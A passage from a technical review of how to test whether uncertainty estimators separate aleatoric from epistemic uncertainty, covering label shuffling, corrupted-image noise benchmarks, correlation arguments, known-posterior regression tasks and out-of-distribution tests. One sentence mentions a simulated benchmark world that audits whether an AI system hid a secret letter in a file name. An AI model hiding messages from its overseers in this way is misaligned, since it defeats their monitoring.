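If the original labels are certain and both groups have balanced classes, AU should be about 1.68 nats in the shuffled group and close to zero in the other. The constant estimator would give 1.03 nats for every image, because 22.5% of all the labels have changed. Repeating the test with the dark group keeps the total amount of noise the same but moves it to the other group. This also guards against a coincidence, such as dark photographs being harder to classify anyway.

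A useful score is the probability that a randomly chosen image from the shuffled group has a higher AU estimate than one from the unshuffled group, with ties counted as half. A constant estimator scores 0.5, and a good one should score close to 1. With plenty of data and moderate noise, EU should change little in either group. A rise in EU is harder to justify in the unshuffled group than in the shuffled group, though shared weights can spread some uncertainty between groups, as in the genomics simulation.

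Shuffling labels within a single class changes nothing, because the labels are all the same. To add noise to one class, the tester has to replace its labels or shuffle them with those of another class.

#### Noise from corrupted images

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) generate more realistic noise in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. They blur or otherwise degrade each image and have a pool of classifiers label the result. For CIFAR-10, they use four classifiers with different architectures and pick one at random for each image to supply the training label. The benchmark has 90 settings: 45 for CIFAR-10, 30 for MNIST and 15 for Adult, a table of census records.

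To measure how much the noise varies within a class, they compare each image's label probabilities, p_i, with the average for its class, p̄:

heterogeneity = average over all images of ‖p_i − p̄‖²

This quantity is zero for class-conditional noise, which includes uniform label shuffling on balanced data. It was positive in all 45 CIFAR-10 settings, for example 0.070 with light frost and 0.219 with heavy pixelation.

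With the benchmark, a tester can train on the original images and use the degraded versions only to generate labels. This option suits the shuffling test particularly well because the inputs are unchanged while the label noise varies from image to image, which avoids the main objection to adding noise to the inputs.

The target for AU has to match how the tester draws the labels. If one of four classifiers supplies the label, the correct entropy is zero when all four vote for the same class, 0.56 nats when they split three to one, and 1.39 nats when all four disagree. The benchmark also provides the average of the classifiers' predicted probabilities. A tester who uses the entropy of that average as the target should also draw the labels from it.

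In this benchmark, the noise rate can rise without any increase in AU. If all four classifiers mistake a degraded image of a bird for a frog, the label is wrong but perfectly predictable, so it adds no AU. Severe corruption makes such errors common. With moderate Gaussian noise in the images, the share of "frog" labels rises by 22 percentage points. The best prediction for many images may then change, and the argument for flat EU no longer applies. Mild settings such as light frost, with a noise rate of about 10%, look safer.

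Islam and colleagues tested methods for learning from noisy labels and didn't measure aleatoric or epistemic estimates, but their results give a reason not to generalise from one kind of noise. Co-Teaching, in which two networks select training examples for each other, reached 65.8% accuracy when imperfect classifiers had mislabeled 47.8% of the clean images, but only 42.8% with 47.3% noise from severe loss of contrast. The pattern of the noise also depends on which classifiers are used, so a tester should check that a result holds with a different set of classifiers.

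### Should AU and EU estimates be uncorrelated?

A quicker test, which needs no retraining, is to compare the aleatoric and epistemic estimates across images and count a high correlation as a failure. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* applies this test to ImageNet, where the entropy split gave rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. The paper concludes that the formulas don't separate the two uncertainties.

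De Jong and colleagues reply that the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties may be correlated too. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* already allows for this by estimating the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet. It compares disagreement among human annotators with the models' epistemic uncertainty and finds a correlation of at most 0.45.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether 0.45 is a fair estimate of the true correlation. If both estimates were correct except for independent random errors, those errors would lower the correlation. Estimates that correlate more strongly than the true values must therefore share errors or partly measure the same uncertainty. But the 0.45 is uncertain too. It uses the models' own EU in place of true EU, and its measure of AU is noisy because it comes from few annotators, which could make the correlation look too low.

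De Jong and colleagues call a high correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates on complex datasets a sign of a well-calibrated model. This claim is too strong because, as they note in their proof, an estimator that reports total uncertainty for both also produces a high correlation. A low correlation doesn't prove that an estimator works either, since two columns of random numbers are uncorrelated.

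#### Tasks with a known posterior

Wizgall and colleagues can compare the estimates with a true correlation because they generate the labels themselves. They keep the inputs of 13 real datasets, draw a function from a known prior, and add noise whose variance they choose at every input. They then compute the correct posterior from the same prior and the training sample, exactly for one family of priors and by sampling for the other two. The 13 datasets, three families of priors, four noise patterns and two ways of choosing the training inputs give 312 regression tasks.

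Across these tasks, the average rank correlation between the posterior variance and true AU is 0.42. Some correlation is correct because noisier observations leave a larger posterior variance, as in the linear regression example. So De Jong and colleagues are right that correlated estimates don't prove a failure, even in a setting that doesn't rely on annotators.

Wizgall and colleagues subtract the true correlation from the estimated one and call the difference *excess entanglement*:

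Δ = ρ(u_e, u_a) − ρ(U_e, U_a)

Here ρ is the rank correlation across inputs. The table gives Δ under two definitions of true EU, the posterior variance alone and the posterior variance plus the squared gap between the model's prediction and the posterior mean.

| Method | Correlation between its estimates | Δ, variance alone | Δ, variance plus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
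| MC-Dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Evidential neural network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

The excess is small relative to the posterior variance for most methods, and Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the problem is less severe than earlier work suggested. The excess is larger under the wider definition because the gap depends less on the noise.

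In the evidential methods, the formula for EU can cause a failure by itself. These methods output the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances, and calculate EU as AU divided by one of those parameters, ν. Unless ν varies enough between inputs, the two estimates must rise and fall together. The data also can't determine ν separately from the other parameters, because different combinations can give exactly the same prediction for the next observation while dividing its uncertainty differently between AU and EU.

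A small Δ doesn't mean the estimates are accurate. Random numbers would have a Δ of −0.42 against the posterior variance. The two most accurate methods overall were based on Gaussian processes, which model a distribution over functions directly, but both had a higher Δ than the deep ensemble. Across all 17 methods, the correlation between the estimates and the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for EU and from 0.42 to 0.86 for AU.

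The four noise patterns are also a good model for the regional shuffling test. They have the same average variance but differ in where the noise is, so an estimator that captures only the average can't distinguish them.

These results cover only regression, and the true values depend on the chosen priors. Methods did somewhat better when the prior resembled their assumptions, though the best and worst methods stayed the same. The correlation of 0.42 is for uncertainty measured as variance. Mutual information measures disagreement relative to the noise, so its correct correlation with aleatoric uncertainty may be quite different. A classifier that uses the entropy split therefore shouldn't be expected to match 0.42.

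### Unfamiliar inputs

Many papers test estimates of epistemic uncertainty (EU) by mixing familiar inputs with *out-of-distribution* ones, which come from a source or class missing from the training data. EU should be higher for the unfamiliar inputs. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher EU than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.

De Jong and colleagues tried this by leaving one class out of the training set at a time. They expected AU to score about 0.5, since a model can't have learned how noisy an unseen class is. For deep ensembles with the entropy split, AU averaged 0.743 over the four datasets and EU averaged 0.741. De Jong and colleagues suspect that the networks map unfamiliar images to the same internal features as familiar ones. They leave this test out of UDE. It may still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it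 can't show whether the two estimates measure different things.

A wine experiment by Wizgall and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the choice of unfamiliar inputs. They trained models on the chemical measurements of white wines and checked whether EU was higher for red ones. Red wines are so different that distance from the training data alone scored 0.98, and the methods' ranking closely matched their ranking by accuracy on the tasks with known posteriors. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the two rankings no longer agreed. The deep ensemble came first with 0.666, while the two best methods from the main benchmark scored 0.534 and 0.547, hardly better than guessing.

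A method can also score well because it was trained on the kind of corruption used in the test. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, the method that best detected corrupted ImageNet images was the only one trained on such corruptions at the same severity. It had no advantage at the next severity level.

Active learning has a related weakness as a test. Selecting examples to label by epistemic uncertainty (EU) should work better than selecting them by aleatoric uncertainty (AU). But when true AU and true EU correlate, a good AU estimate may be closer to true EU than a poor EU estimate is. De Jong and colleagues therefore don't use active learning to judge how well a method separates the two.

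### Annotators and exact probabilities

Annotator disagreement provides an AU target for each image, which the shuffling test lacks. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, nearly all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with annotator disagreement on ImageNet. These scores are hard to judge because many images have tied values, so even a perfect estimator couldn't reach 1, and nobody knows the highest possible score. The earlier objection to the FER+ faces also applies, since some of the disagreement may belong with EU.

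Measuring label entropy with only a few annotators adds error. If 90% of people would call an image a cat and 10% a dog, its label entropy is 0.33 nats. Ten annotators would all agree 35% of the time, and the measured entropy would then be zero.

Dai and colleagues avoid using annotators by simulating the whole process that produces the labels. Their benchmark has three worlds: peer review, credit risk, and an audit of whether an AI system has hidden a secret letter in a file name. Models read a short memo about each case and estimate the probability of an outcome. Because a known rule determines the outcome from visible and hidden factors, Dai and colleagues can calculate the exact probability given the memo.

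In the peer review and credit worlds, removing information from the memo and increasing a random influence that the memo never reveals both make the outcome less predictable. Both changes raise aleatoric uncertainty (AU), which always depends on the available features. Of the two, increasing the random influence is closer to shuffling labels because it leaves the inputs unchanged.

It also produces noise that depends on the input. In the peer review world, a submission without a serious flaw is accepted if its quality score plus a random number between −5 and 5 is at least 11.5. The random number is zero 72% of the time. With all the quality factors visible, a submission that scores 12 is accepted 86% of the time, because only a negative number leads to rejection. One that scores 17 is always accepted. If a tester doubled the chance of every nonzero value, the acceptance rate for the submission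 that scores 12 would fall to 72% and its AU would rise from 0.40 to 0.59 nats, while the AU for the one that scores 17 would stay at zero. The best prediction for both would still be acceptance.

An estimator that reports one average for all submissions would fail such a test. Dai and colleagues haven't run it. They compare the single probability that each of 16 models reports for a case with the exact one. The resulting error combines every source and doesn't separate AU from EU. To run the test, someone would have to train a classifier on the memos at several noise levels, draw repeated predictions, and compare AU with the exact entropy of each case. The memos come from fixed templates and the outcomes have only two classes, so a good result would still need to be checked on the data the model will be used on.
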